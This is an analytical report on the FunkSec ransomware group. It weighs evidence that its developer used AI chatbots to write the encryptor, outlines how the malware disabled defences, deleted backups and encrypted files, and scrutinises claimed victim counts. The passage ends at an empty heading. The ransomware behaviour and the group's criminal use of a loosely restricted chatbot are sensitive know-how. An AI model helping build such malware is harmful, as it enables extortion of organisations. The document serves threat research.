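# FunkSec: the ransomware group that used AI to write its malware

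## Who were FunkSec, and how did the group operate?

FunkSec was a small group of online extortionists active from late 2024 to March 2025, with at least one member apparently in Algeria. In December 2024 they named more than 85 organisations as victims, more than any other ransomware group that month, according to Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025). Most later accounts of the group rely on this report by Check Point, an Israeli security company. Its researchers also found signs that AI had helped write the group's malicious software, and the people behind it appeared to be beginners.

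Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files, scrambling them so that only someone with the right key can read them. The attacker then demands payment for restoring them. The program that locks the files is called an encryptor, and a program that restores them is a decryptor. Because a firm with good backups can ignore such a demand, many groups also copy the data before they lock it and threaten to publish it, a tactic called double extortion.

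To carry out the threat, a group runs a leak site, where it names its victims and posts or sells their data. The site is usually on the Tor network, which hides where it is hosted. *Take Me Down to Funksec Town* (Price and Spiteri, 2024), a report for the threat-intelligence company Cyjax, describes how the pressure usually builds. The group first threatens to publish the victim's name. If that fails, it posts proof of the theft, such as screenshots of internal folders or samples of customer records, sometimes with a countdown. When the time runs out, the group gives the data away or sells it. An organisation listed on such a site is only a claimed victim, because the group can list anyone, whether or not anyone has confirmed an attack.

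FunkSec also presented itself as a ransomware-as-a-service business, in which one group supplies the ransomware and others, called affiliates, carry out attacks with it and share the proceeds. Affiliates don't need to know how to write malware. Before FunkSec existed, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Ransomware extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* that criminals no longer needed advanced knowledge of computing to do serious damage.

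### Chronology

The name FunkSec surfaced on cybercrime forums in the autumn of 2024. Price and Spiteri found users posting stolen data on behalf of a "Funksec group" as early as September. Check Point Research dates the group's debut to October, when a user called DesertStorm introduced FunkSec on Breached Forum, a message board for stolen data, with a YouTube video. The video supposedly contained a leaked call between Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Check Point's researchers judged the recording clearly AI-generated. DesertStorm kept posting leaks, most of them unverified, until the forum banned the account in November.

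Sources disagree about when the leak site opened. Price and Spiteri say the group probably created it in September. But Malpedia, an online malware catalogue, cites the same Cyjax report in its *FunkSec* entry and gives late November to early December, so the September date may be a slip or a later edit. *FunkSec*, a profile by the security company Bitdefender, gives late November in one passage and December in another. Check Point Research says December. The later dates look right, since the forum advertisement Cyjax found for the site was posted on 3 December.

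On that day the site had three pages. One listed 11 claimed victims. Another offered a free tool for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. The third, titled "RANSOM", held only a misspelt notice that something was coming soon. Cyber Daily's *Inside FunkSec, the self-taught hackers supported by AI code* (2025) dates the first listings to 4 December, with 13 victims that day. That can't be quite right if Cyjax had already counted 11.

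On 15 December, someone uploaded source code for an encryptor to VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus programs. The first known sample of the finished program followed on 31 December. Zezula (2025), in *Decrypted*, an analysis for the antivirus company Gen, infers from these dates that the gang began with data theft and extortion and only later added encryption. The dates alone don't prove this, because a program may exist before anyone uploads it, but the empty "RANSOM" page makes his inference a good deal more likely.

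New versions then came quickly, some only days apart. By early January the group was advertising version 1.5 with a screenshot showing that only three antivirus engines flagged it. The same month, it opened a discussion forum and announced a partnership with FSociety, an extortion group that had its own ransomware. An auction site and version 2.0 of the encryptor followed in February. The group also cleared most of the old listings off its site. SOCRadar's *Dark Web Profile* (2025) reproduces the accompanying notice, which promised new attacks and invited anyone who wanted the older data to ask for it. The group also planned a "FunkSec 3.0", a scheme called Hexagon Extortion. Bitdefender reports that under this scheme the group would launch DDoS attacks on victims and go after their families and connections.

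The listings stopped in mid-March 2025. Zezula dates the latest known victim to 15 March, while The Hacker News (2025) gives 18 March as the last day the group added a victim to the site. In July Gen declared the ransomware dead and released a free decryptor. Nobody has publicly established why the group stopped. The Record's *Decryptor released for FunkSec ransomware* reports that Gen did not reply when a reporter asked why.

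### The members

Raconteur reported that Check Point estimated FunkSec had four members, while Cyber Daily says it had at least four. Both figures are uncertain because outsiders know the members only by their online handles, and one person can use several.

FunkSec's most prominent figure was Scorpion, who used the name DesertStorm on Breached Forum and Scorpionlord elsewhere. DesertStorm's YouTube profile gave Russia as a location, while a video link indicated an upload from Brazil. DesertStorm then posted screenshots on the forum that showed a location in Algeria and a French-language keyboard. An associate called XTN publicly pointed out the mistake, but DesertStorm left the screenshots up.

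The malware also pointed to Algeria. Most versions reached VirusTotal from there, as did the source code, and one variant of the ransom note used the name of an Algerian hacking group. Check Point Research concluded that the developer was probably inexperienced and based in Algeria. Uploaders can disguise where they are, and this group had already given one false location, but it would be strange to stage a mistake and have a colleague draw attention to it. The contact page of the group's auction site gave map coordinates in London, and Bitdefender considered whether the city was a base or a decoy. The coordinates were more likely a joke, because they are those of the London Eye, the Ferris wheel on the Thames.

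After the forum banned DesertStorm, a user called El_Farado took over promoting FunkSec there. In a November 2024 post quoted by Cyber Daily, El_Farado wrote, "I wanna learn hacking website and databases." In another thread, El_Farado asked what hackers do with leaked data, although El_Farado's own forum signature advertised a leak site. El_Farado later had the badges "admin", "hacker" and "lord" on FunkSec's own forum, but Bitdefender notes that these don't carry much weight.

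Less is known about the others. DesertStorm tagged a user called Blako in posts about FunkSec, but Blako never became active on the forums. XTN gave "El Farado's room" as a location and had some connection with a "data sorting" service on the group's site. Check Point's researchers couldn't fully determine what the service was for. Scorpionlord and El_Farado registered on Keybase, a service for linking online accounts, on the same day, and Blako registered a few days later. All this is consistent with either a few friends working together or two people using many accounts.

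Sentap, who moderated the FunkSec forum and helped manage the auctions, may have been a more experienced recruit. Bitdefender notes that a user with that name leaked data on RaidForums, an earlier criminal forum, from autumn 2021 to early 2022. However, a shared username is weak evidence that this was the same person.

Scorpion admitted that the group lacked technical know-how, according to Check Point Research. The ransomware's author described himself to the researchers as "a developer and not a coder". Sergey Shykevich, who leads threat intelligence at Check Point, told Raconteur he took this to mean that the author understood how programming works and knew what he wanted, and used AI and other people to produce it.

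### Prices and business model

FunkSec charged for nearly everything it had, and its prices were low. It sometimes asked for as little as $10,000 to restore a victim's data or refrain from publishing it. SonicWall's *Funksec Ransomware Teams Up with Another Ransomware Group* gives the typical demand as 0.1 bitcoin, about the same sum at the time. (Bitdefender's figure of $105,700 for 0.01 bitcoin is a mistake, since that was roughly the price of one whole bitcoin.) By comparison, Halcyon's *Ransomware on the Move* (2025) puts the median demand of Fog, a ransomware group active in the same weeks, above $200,000.

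Halcyon also describes two of FunkSec's offers from December 2024. In one, the group claimed to have stolen 1.3 gigabytes of data from a major power grid operator in East Asia and demanded $10,000. If the operator didn't pay, others could buy the data for $5,000. In the other, the group offered administrative access to the website of a government research centre in the same region, along with sensitive data, for $1,000. Shykevich called the approach "spray-and-pray", which means collecting small payments from many victims rather than seeking out rich ones.

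Bitdefender found that FunkSec had also made much larger demands, at one point pricing the decryptor alone at $500,000 and asking for $1 million to decrypt a victim's network devices. By February 2025 the group was offering to decrypt two files free as a sample. Bitdefender suggests that FunkSec may have cut its prices after repeatedly failing to collect. That is plausible, but Halcyon had already recorded the $10,000 demand in December, so the group may well have been asking high and low prices during the same period, without a settled pricing strategy.

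FunkSec's business combined ransom demands with selling stolen data. On its leak site, the group said it would publish stolen data on one page and demand ransoms on another. According to Bitdefender's reconstruction, in January 2025 the group would attack an organisation or obtain its data some other way, announce the breach, and offer the data for sale in a marketplace on the site. Some of the data came from earlier thefts by others.

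In early February the group replaced the marketplace with FunkBID, an auction site where outside sellers could also offer data. FunkSec took a cut of unknown size. Auction lots went for between $100 and $1,000. KillSec, another group that had moved from political hacking into ransomware, priced the data on its site at $5,000 to $350,000, according to Rapid7's *From Ideology to Financial Gain* (2025). When Bitdefender looked at FunkBID, the sections for hacking tools, source code and malware were empty.

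Only premium members could bid. Membership cost $100 and let people exchange files on the forum and use a ChatGPT tool and a simple program for building ransomware. It also came with 20% of FunkSec's sales. If each member received 20%, five members would have taken all the income, so either the offer meant something narrower or the group hadn't worked out the total.

FunkSec also offered the ransomware itself for sale, at one time for $1,000 in bitcoin. SentinelOne's *FunkLocker Ransomware*, titled after the group's name for its encryptor, describes a $100 fee for lifetime access as an affiliate. For that fee, a buyer got a copy of the program with a unique password key and could choose the folders to encrypt, the text of the ransom note and the wallpaper the victim would see.

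How the group got into its victims' systems is mostly unclear. Price and Spiteri knew of no method when they wrote in December. SentinelOne did find that FunkSec gave away a doctored copy of Avast's antivirus software that installed version 1.5 of its ransomware. Avast belongs to Gen, the company that later released the free decryptor.

### Politics

FunkSec also claimed a political cause. It aligned itself with the "Free Palestine" movement and said it was targeting the United States because of American support for Israel, according to SC Media's *FunkSec ransomware chases notoriety with AI-assisted code*. It also declared India a target. The group defaced websites and ran small DDoS attacks, the usual methods of hacktivists, people who hack for a political cause. SentinelOne found that FunkSec listed the targets of these attacks among its victims. Scorpion professed the same cause in conversation.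 When a user calling himself bjorka, the name of a known Indonesian hacktivist, proposed that FunkSec pay him $1,000 to get its logo tattooed, Scorpion answered that the money would go to Palestine before it went to a scammer.

FunkSec also linked itself to two defunct groups. It called the hacktivist group Cyb3r Fl00d its "old group", and one version of its ransom note was nearly identical to the usual one but used the name Ghost Algéria. Check Point Research thinks FunkSec was probably borrowing well-known names to gain credibility. SentinelOne takes the Algerian link more seriously, having found the Ghost Algéria logo in early copies of the ransomware and seen some of the same people in FunkSec and in Algerian hacktivist circles. The Algerian link is probably the more credible of the two, because the branding was in the software itself before FunkSec had much of an audience to impress,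 while the evidence for Cyb3r Fl00d is a screenshot and the group's own claim.

Rapid7 treats FunkSec as a hacktivist group that turned to crime, like KillSec and GhostSec. GhostSec was a hacktivist group for about eight years before it launched a ransomware service in 2023. If FunkSec changed in the same way, it did so in about three months, from its first forum posts to its leak site, and it was selling or giving away other people's data the whole time.

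Shykevich thinks money was the main motive. The choice of victims supports this, at least against the political explanation. SOCRadar counted claimed victims in 47 countries. The 20 in the United States and 19 in India are consistent with the group's political rhetoric, but Israel had only between three and six, the same range as Mongolia, Colombia and Egypt, and the list also included organisations in Lebanon, Tunisia and Morocco. In its written report, Check Point is less certain about motive and says the group's primary goal seemed to be visibility and recognition. That view has some support too. After The Record covered the group's emergence, FunkSec listed the publication's owner, Recorded Future News, and one of its reporters on the leak site, without claiming to have stolen anything from either.

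## What shows that AI helped write the malware, and did the malware work?

Security companies often called FunkSec's ransomware "AI-powered". The claim is that its developer used a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can write prose and computer code on request, to help write the program. That makes it AI-assisted malware, but the finished encryptor needed no AI to run, and nobody has reported finding an AI system inside it that makes decisions during an attack. In *FunkSec’s FunkLocker*, an analysis for the malware-testing company ANY.RUN, Eldritch ran a sample that locked files without contacting any outside server, so it can't have been using a model online. Some other malware does rely on a model while it runs, and IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* gives PromptLock and PromptSpy as examples.

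### What the group said

The best evidence that AI helped write the ransomware comes from Check Point's Shykevich, who told Raconteur that the developer had admitted to the company's researchers that he used generative AI. The public has only this second-hand account, and Check Point's written report of 10 January 2025 doesn't mention the admission. The admission also doesn't establish how much of the code came from AI, since Shykevich understood that other people had helped as well.

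FunkSec also had a reason to exaggerate its use of AI. Rapid7 found the group proudly promoting itself as AI-driven, and a reputation for new technology may have helped it sell its ransomware to strangers. Rapid7 wrote that AI had "allegedly" generated some of the code, but further on it treated the group's reliance on AI-based tools as a fact and used it to explain how quickly FunkSec had moved from hacktivism to crime for profit.

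The group's posts are only indirect evidence that AI helped write the ransomware. Bitdefender found updates about early versions of the ransomware alongside references to a tool called ReactGPT. In other messages, the group published an AI tool's description of the ransomware. Check Point Research thinks members gave the tool their source code and posted its answer. A chatbot can explain code that a person wrote, so this doesn't show that AI helped write it. Still, someone who asks a chatbot to describe their ransomware has probably also asked for help writing it.

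According to *AI Deep Dive Part 3*, an article by Arete, a company that responds to cyberattacks, FunkSec's leader said in an interview that the members supplied the ideas and AI did the programming. The AI was supposedly the group's own "WormGPT" module, a name first used for a chatbot sold to criminals. Arete takes this to mean that FunkSec developed its own AI models.

That is probably too generous, because Check Point Research found that the group had made the chatbot it released for malicious uses with Miniapps, a platform for creating AI applications, often with fewer restrictions than ChatGPT. Setting up a bot on such a platform is far easier than training a model. If this bot was the "WormGPT" of the interview, the group had customised someone else's system. The chatbot shows that members knew how to get an AI tool to help with crime, and they had also used AI for the fake Trump call,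 but neither fact shows that AI wrote the encryptor.

Zezula writes that the group used AI to create tools and templates for phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malware), but that it put AI's contribution at only about 20% of its operations. The figure can't be traced to an original statement. Zezula cites only unnamed "sources", and Arete's account of the interview doesn't include it. Even if the group did give this figure, it would reveal little about AI's role in the malware. An extortion group's operations also include finding victims, stealing data, posting listings and negotiating payment, so AI could have written the whole encryptor and still accounted for a fifth of the work.

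In a January 2025 forum post titled "Clarification Regarding Recent Events", the forum's moderator, Sentap, said it was nonsense that AI had "whipped up" the ransomware, Bitdefender reports. Sentap helped run the group's sales and may have worried that customers would think an AI-written product was shoddy. Sentap may also have meant only that people had done much of the work, which fits what Shykevich understood from the developer. The developer's admission should count for more, because he was in a better position to know how he wrote the ransomware, and Sentap may have joined after the first versions existed.

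### Traces in the code

Comments in source code are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. Check Point Research found that the scripts FunkSec gave away, including its DDoS tool, had extensive comments in perfect English, while the members wrote very basic English elsewhere. The ransomware's source code had a similar pattern. Bitdefender also noticed the contrast between the comments and the broken English on the group's site and forum.

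This evidence covers only part of the software, because compilers, which turn source code into runnable programs, discard comments. Check Point's researchers could read the comments in the scripts and in the source file that someone uploaded on 15 December, but that file was a prototype with only some of the later program's functions. They had to work backwards from machine instructions to analyse the finished encryptor.

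People with poor English can have fluent comments in their code for other reasons. They may have copied the code from a public project, put their own notes through a translation program, or had help from someone who wrote better English. By January FunkSec did have an apparently fluent writer, Sentap, whose posts Bitdefender thought resembled the speech of the American South, although a chatbot may have written them. Copying is a less likely explanation because the same style appears in several tools, written in at least two programming languages, and code from different programmers usually looks different. AI is the simpler explanation, though not the only one.

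Kaspersky's *Inside FunkSec* (2025), a press release from the Russian antivirus company, adds three more signs: generic placeholder comments, such as one marking where an "actual check" should go; functions that the developer included but never used; and commands for different operating systems that didn't fit together. An LLM often produces code like this when a user asks for one piece at a time and never tells it to clean up the result, but so does a beginner who assembles a program from online tutorials. Unused functions are also normal in unfinished software, and FunkSec was releasing new versions days apart. The mismatched commands are perhaps the strongest sign, because someone writing only for Windows would have little reason to type commands for anything else, though they could have come from a copied example.

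The finished program was also repetitive. Check Point Research found that it called its directory-encryption routine five times, where typical ransomware would call it once. Another routine ran twice in a row. The researchers traced part of the repetition to duplicated code in which only a fixed value changed, and one of those values looks like a password someone typed as a test. Compilers can also cause repetition by copying a function into each place that uses it, and Check Point warns that Rust, the language of the encryptor, does this aggressively.

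Bitdefender says this redundancy supports the view that the group used AI and didn't test the result properly. The redundancy is better evidence of poor testing than of AI use, because people were copying and pasting blocks of code long before LLMs existed. Bitdefender also found that early versions shared properties with malware used by Ghost Algeria, so some of the redundancy may have come from older code.

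Eldritch says the malware was probably written by asking an AI for a snippet, pasting it in and asking for the next one. The encryptor's behavior fits that description, because it starts a separate Windows tool for each step. But Eldritch also says that the list of services the encryptor shuts down looks like the work of someone who studied them individually and didn't check how they depended on each other, which sounds more like a person than an AI.

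Researchers have had to rely on signs like these with other malware too. IBM examined Slopoly, a script that another ransomware group used in early 2026, and found extensive comments, carefully named variables and an unused function. The comments also described an ability to disguise itself that the script didn't have. The researchers concluded that an LLM had probably written it, but they couldn't tell which one. FunkSec's encryptor was a compiled program, and IBM's researchers warned that such programs are much harder to judge than scripts.

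Automatic detectors of AI-written code wouldn't settle whether AI helped write the malware. *From Tokens to Files* (2026), a study of such detectors, found that the rate of false alarms depended heavily on the programming language, and in the worst case was about ten times the overall rate. Verdicts on single lines or blocks were also much less reliable than verdicts on whole files, so any argument that rests on one odd comment or one unused function calls for caution.

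Judging by the code alone, AI probably helped write the malware, and the developer's admission makes this very likely. Nobody has shown how much of the encryptor AI wrote, which model the developer used, or whether he could have written it without AI.

### What stronger proof looks like

A later case gives an idea of what evidence is missing for FunkSec. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) describes a malware framework for which the researchers obtained the developer's working files. The developer had used an AI coding assistant called TRAE SOLO, which automatically saved parts of his instructions. He apparently copied those files to a server along with the source code and left the folder open to the public. The researchers compared the AI-generated plans and coding rules with the finished code and found that they matched closely. A dated test file showed that the program was working,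 at more than 88,000 lines, about a week after the project began. The researchers also gave the plans to the same kind of tool and got similar code.

Nobody has published FunkSec's prompts, its conversation logs or a dated record of what the AI produced. Check Point Research nevertheless cites FunkSec in the VoidLink article as a case with "solid evidence" of AI-generated malware. A year earlier, it had written that the tools were "likely" AI-assisted. The developer's admission may explain the firmer wording, but the published evidence supports only the weaker claim that the malware was AI-assisted.

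An AI company could in principle supply the missing evidence by finding the group's accounts in its records, but no provider is known to have done so publicly. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) has a case study about the sale of AI-generated ransomware as a service, but its headings don't connect the case to FunkSec. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, months after FunkSec's last listings. The lack of a public report is weak evidence against AI use, because the group may have relied on smaller services and providers don't publish every account they close.

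### How the encryptor worked

The encryptor ran only on Windows. It first checked whether it had administrator privileges and tried to obtain them if it didn't. Then it weakened the computer's defences, deleted the backup copies that Windows keeps, and closed a fixed list of programs and services. After that it searched for files, wrote an encrypted copy of each one with the ending ".funksec", and deleted the original. The victim got a ransom note that, according to Check Point Research, contained many emojis.

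The malware's encryption and the drives it searched changed between versions, which explains some of the disagreement among researchers. The December prototype combined two standard encryption methods, AES and RSA. AES uses the same secret key to lock and unlock data, while RSA uses a public key to lock it and a private key to unlock it. SentinelOne describes the same combination in a version that searched only the computer's C: drive. But Check Point Research and Zezula examined programs that searched every drive and used a different method, ChaCha20. Pasca (2025), in *Hybrid Analysis Deep Dive Into Allegedly AI-Generated FunkSec Ransomware*, found XChaCha20, a variant of ChaCha20, in version 1.5.

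In ransomware of this kind, the attackers normally keep the RSA private key to themselves, so that the victim has to buy it. IBM found this arrangement in Interlock, the ransomware that the Slopoly group used. But SentinelOne describes a version of FunkSec's ransomware that generated the private key on the victim's computer. SentinelOne doesn't explain what happened to the key next. A victim might have recovered it if it stayed there, but if the program discarded it, not even FunkSec could have restored the files.

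Kaspersky found another difference, which was that the program only encrypted files unless it was run with a password, in which case it also collected sensitive data to steal. SentinelOne had found that each paying affiliate received a password key, so this may have been the version for customers. A researcher who ran this version without the password would have seen only the encryption.

### Why it often failed

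Zezula reports that the samples "mostly fail to work", though he doesn't give a count. One cause he identifies is that some of them depended on downloading an image from Imgur, a public image-sharing site, to use as the victim's desktop wallpaper. In the version Pasca analyzed, nothing happened to the files if the download failed, so a broken link or an office network that blocked Imgur would have stopped the attack.

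Making the encryption depend on the wallpaper looks like a programming mistake, since the wallpaper is only decoration and encryption is the program's purpose. An LLM could have made this mistake, but so could a beginner who never tested the program offline.

A missing image may also explain why Shykevich told Raconteur in early 2025 that the ransomware worked, while Zezula found in July that it mostly didn't. Malware Analysis Space's *FunkSec Ransomware and Rust Reverse Analysis* (2025), a blog post by an independent analyst, records that one of the images was still available on 22 January. Zezula later listed the same image among those the samples needed. If Imgur then removed it, programs that had worked in January would have stopped working without any change to their code. None of these accounts confirms that the image was removed, so this remains a guess.

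Some samples did encrypt files. SonicWall ran one in its laboratory early in 2025, and it locked the files, restarted the computer and left a ransom note. The sample that Eldritch ran also encrypted files, without downloading anything. Check Point's report of January 2025 already lists that same file, so it was an early sample. Gen's report lists it too. But Eldritch found other builds "barely functional".

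Laboratory tests can also make malware look more broken than it is. Some builds did not run when they detected a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers use to study malware safely. A sample that did nothing in a laboratory might therefore have worked on a victim's computer. Zezula doesn't say how many of the samples that failed in his tests, if any, failed for this reason.

Even when the encryptor worked, it wasted disk space. Zezula found that it divided each file into 128-byte blocks and added 48 bytes of extra data to every block. An encrypted file was therefore 37.5% larger than the original. The program also wrote the new copy before it deleted the old one, so the computer needed room for both. A company with a 200-gigabyte database would have needed another 275 gigabytes of free space to encrypt it. Interlock, by contrast, adds its encrypted key once per file.

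Researchers disagree about which files the program encrypted. Zezula lists many file types and writes that the ransomware encrypted everything except these, while Check Point Research and Pasca describe a list of types that it targeted. Check Point Research and Pasca are more likely to be right, because Zezula's list includes Word documents, spreadsheets, PDFs and databases, and most victims would have little reason to pay if they could still open those. But the list also includes program files, which the Interlock ransomware does not encrypt. Encrypting those can stop a computer from working, and then the victim can't read the ransom note.

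FunkSec's program shut down a service that Windows needs to display the desktop. In Eldritch's test, the screen went black, and nobody could see the ransom note on the desktop without restarting the machine. The program also tried to close applications that weren't running, which produced a string of errors. Pasca found that version 1.5 copied itself to every available drive and reported each one as a USB stick, whatever kind of drive it was. It also tried to connect to addresses on a local network, which Pasca took as a sign that the developer hadn't finished it.

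Kaspersky, by contrast, praised the software's "sophisticated technical architecture". The company was impressed that one program combined encryption, data theft and the removal of its own traces, and that an affiliate could use it without extra components. Kaspersky may have had a better version than the other researchers. But its press release describes what the program contained without reporting whether it ran properly, and its own researchers had found placeholders where working checks should have been. Kaspersky also lists the ability to stop more than 50 processes and services among the program's advanced features, but in Eldritch's test that feature blacked out the screen and hid the ransom note.

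## How much harm did FunkSec do?

No organisation appears to have publicly confirmed a FunkSec attack, and no ransom payment is publicly known. The group became famous for the number of claimed victims on its leak site, where it could post any name it liked. Security companies disagree on how many it listed.

### The competing totals

*Ransomware Groups*, a page on the public tracker Ransomware.live, which covers hundreds of extortion groups, lists 172 claimed victims of FunkSec, the highest count. According to Raconteur, the security company NCC Group counted 103 FunkSec attacks in December 2024 alone, 35 more than it counted for Cl0p, a well-established Russian-language group.

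| Period or date of count | Claimed victims | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 3 December 2024 | 11 | Price and Spiteri | Leak site |
| December 2024 | More than 85 | Check Point Research | Leak site |
| December 2024 | 103 | NCC Group, in Raconteur | Not stated |
| To late January 2025 | 129 | SOCRadar | Leak site |
| To February 2025 | More than 120 | Bitdefender | Not stated |
| Whole period | 113 | Zezula | Leak site |
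| Whole period | 172 | Ransomware.live | Leak sites and press reports |

Nearly all of these figures are counts of what FunkSec posted. Ransomware.live uses software to collect listings from ransomware groups' sites and also includes attacks reported in the press, according to Julien Mousqueton, who runs it. The press reports may not add much independent evidence, because reporters often learn of an attack from the same listings.

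Zezula's total of 113 is hard to reconcile with the others. If NCC Group was right about December, his total leaves only ten victims for the following two and a half months, yet SOCRadar had already counted 129 by late January. The most likely explanation is that FunkSec deleted most of its old listings in early February, so anyone counting after that would have found fewer. Ransomware.live keeps old records, including victims of groups that stopped posting in 2021. But Zezula's timeline starts with the listings of 4 December, so he had some record of the early ones, and the deletions may not explain the whole gap.

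### What the list contained

Some of FunkSec's data came from earlier hacktivist leaks. Check Point Research says in one passage that "many" of the datasets were recycled and in another refers to "some instances", but gives no number. Bitdefender found that FunkSec also claimed as victims numerous organisations that established ransomware groups had already hit. FunkSec would obtain the leaked data and threaten to distribute it again. Bitdefender thinks this is how the group kept adding names to its list of victims in early 2025 while it was still working on its encryptor.

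A second round of extortion can still do harm, because the organisation has to deal with another threat and more criminals may get its customers' records. But it doesn't involve a new break-in, and Bitdefender concluded that FunkSec's own code had probably affected far fewer organisations than the 80 or more the group claimed in December.

FunkSec's busiest month was December 2024, but the first known sample of its finished encryptor dates from December 31. Most of the December listings therefore probably involved stolen or recycled data and no encryption, as Zezula inferred.

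Price and Spiteri found that FunkSec marked its first breaches as "done" and linked to downloads of the data on public file-sharing services. A download can show that the data exists, but not who stole it or when. There was even less evidence of theft for other names FunkSec listed, which included targets of its DDoS attacks, as well as Recorded Future News and its reporter, from whom the group hadn't even claimed to steal anything.

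The list is therefore weak evidence of the group's strategy. SOCRadar counted 24 technology companies, 21 government bodies, 15 business-services firms and 12 educational institutions, among others. It concluded that FunkSec focused on sectors where downtime and lost data have immediate consequences, which makes victims more likely to pay. But if much of the data was second-hand, the mix of sectors may only reflect what was available on criminal forums.

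Other criminals recycled FunkSec's claims. In January 2025, according to Bitdefender, a group calling itself Babuk 2, also known as Bjorka, listed victims that FunkSec and the ransomware group LockBit had already claimed. Statistics could therefore attribute one theft to three groups. Ransomware.live's entry for Babuk 2, *Ransomware Group*, describes someone who failed to make money selling public databases and then presented public breaches as ransomware attacks. The entry lists 179 victims, more than any count of FunkSec's.

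Trackers don't always remove doubtful cases from their totals. Ransomware.live warns that one entry, with 344 victims, belongs to a data broker, not a ransomware group. It also lists one victim for La Piovra, which it identifies as a training exercise by a security company. These warnings appear in the individual entries, so someone adding up the numbers can easily miss them.

### The search for confirmed victims

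Sergey Shykevich of Check Point told Raconteur that he believed many of FunkSec's victims were real, although the group might also have claimed attacks it didn't carry out. His view deserves some weight because Check Point studied the group closely and spoke to the ransomware's developer. Raconteur didn't name any of the real victims or report how he distinguished them from the others.

The Sorbonne in Paris was one of the most famous names on the list. Ransomware.live's *sorbonne-universite.fr* (2025) dates the listing to 7 March 2025. FunkSec claimed to have copied 20 gigabytes of files and gave the university about 12 days to pay an undisclosed ransom, according to *Sorbonne University in Paris claimed by AI-powered Funksec ransomware*, a notice from GÉANT, which runs Europe's academic computer network.

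The Sorbonne did suffer a cyberattack at some point. Another notice, GÉANT's *Information on the cyber attack on Sorbonne University*, describes an incident that damaged several digital tools but didn't stop the university from operating. The notice is undated and doesn't mention FunkSec, so it may describe a different attack and doesn't confirm the group's claim.

There is even less information about the University of Rennes, which FunkSec listed a day after the Sorbonne. Ransomware.live's *univ-rennes.fr* (2025) has an AI-generated description that calls the web address "likely associated" with the university. For both French universities, the tracker's estimated attack date is just the day it found the listing.

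Apostol (2025), in *FunkSec Hacking Group Claims Breach of UNIMORE University's Systems*, reported on 12 March that FunkSec claimed to have taken about 1,000 files from the intranet of the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia (UNIMORE) in Italy. The files supposedly included data from U-Gov, a platform for managing staff, finances and planning. The group set a deadline of 20 March and said it would follow the leak with a DDoS attack. The university had not issued an official statement when Apostol wrote.

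Italy's Ministry of Universities and Research later described the case in a brochure, *Ransomware*. According to the ministry, FunkSec published a first batch of files as proof, and extracts and a countdown appeared on channels linked to the group. That is better evidence than a listing alone, although the ministry doesn't report that anyone checked where the files came from. The ministry also notes that international trackers included UNIMORE among the victims for March, but such trackers normally get their information from the leak site.

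The brochure's other example is an attack on Roma Tre University in Rome on the night of 8 May 2025. It knocked out most of the university's digital services, and some were back by the following evening. The ministry describes the damage and repairs in that case, but for UNIMORE it describes only what the criminals claimed and posted.

FunkSec's deadlines for the Sorbonne (around 19 March) and UNIMORE (20 March) both fell after the group's last known listing. It is unclear from these accounts whether FunkSec ever published the rest of the files. It may have disappeared before carrying out its threats.

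One attack with a known payment is sometimes mentioned in connection with FunkSec. The Stack's *Teenage n00bs and criminal syndicates* reports a talk by Clement Domingo, a French security researcher who had helped an architectural firm after a break-in. Two hackers, aged 15 and 18, had found one of the firm's storage drives exposed to the internet. They demanded $8,000 to unlock its files, and the firm paid because it had no backups.

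Domingo was speaking at a Kaspersky event in Madrid as the company released new findings about FunkSec, and The Stack covered the talk and the findings in one article. But the article doesn't identify the hackers behind the break-in as members or customers of FunkSec. The small ransom and apparent inexperience would fit the group, but Domingo argued that unskilled teenagers with ready-made malware often attack small businesses, so the firm shouldn't be counted as a FunkSec victim without better evidence.

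### Why victims may stay silent

FunkSec may have had victims even though no cases have been confirmed. Organisations often have good reasons to keep quiet about attacks. MUR warns Italian universities that ransomware can damage their reputation, and advises victims to follow the guidance of experts and the authorities rather than spread the news to the public. Outsiders would struggle to tell a university that took this advice from one that had never had a break-in.

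Data theft is also easier to miss than encryption. If someone copies files and leaves the computers running, staff may not notice, and the organisation may be unable to tell whether a later claim of theft is true. Victims that pay quickly may never appear on a leak site.

A lack of public reports is still more informative when the alleged attack would have been hard to hide. If FunkSec had locked the main systems of more than a hundred organisations, at least a few would probably have had visible outages that somebody traced to the group. The record fits fewer encryption attacks, along with thefts that outsiders couldn't see and a lot of recycled data.

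### Payments

Nobody has published evidence that a particular victim paid FunkSec. WatchGuard's *Ransomware*, an unfinished entry in the security company's database, lists a bitcoin address for the group and 13 victims, but no ransom amounts. Bitcoin transactions are public, so anyone can look up payments to that address, but a payment alone wouldn't show whether the money came from a ransom, a sale of data or a member of the group. FunkSec may also have used other addresses.

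If all 172 claimed victims had paid $10,000, about the lowest ransom researchers reported, FunkSec would have collected $1.72 million. It probably made far less from ransoms, unless a victim paid one of its occasional much larger demands. Bitdefender suspected that the group had repeatedly failed to collect. Bitdefender also found a guide to laundering cryptocurrency on FunkSec's forum, but that shows only that someone there was interested in hiding money.

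### The free decryptor

The best sign that FunkSec's encryptor harmed real organisations is Zezula's report that Avast had been working with law-enforcement agencies to help victims recover their files. He doesn't say how many victims Avast helped or who they were. Gen released a free decryptor under its Avast brand on 29 July 2025 because, Zezula writes, Avast now considered the ransomware dead.

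Researchers have a practical reason to keep such a tool private while a group is active, because criminals who learn that someone can unlock their victims' files can look for the weakness and fix it in the next version. Zezula doesn't explain what weakness Avast used. FunkSec's last known listing was more than four months old when the tool was made public, so the release probably did little to help the group.

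The decryptor searches the drives or folders that the user selects and tries to restore any files that FunkSec's ransomware encrypted. By default, it first backs up the encrypted files in case something goes wrong. The European Cybercrime Centre, part of the EU's police agency Europol, shared the tool. It is also available through No More Ransom, a public collection that includes dozens of other free decryptors.

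The Record reported that Avast was working to help the "alleged 113 victims" decrypt their files. But 113 was the number of names on FunkSec's leak site, and many of those may have had nothing to decrypt. Avast's decryption tool also couldn't undo the harm to anyone whose data FunkSec had already published or sold.

### How the counts misled threat assessments

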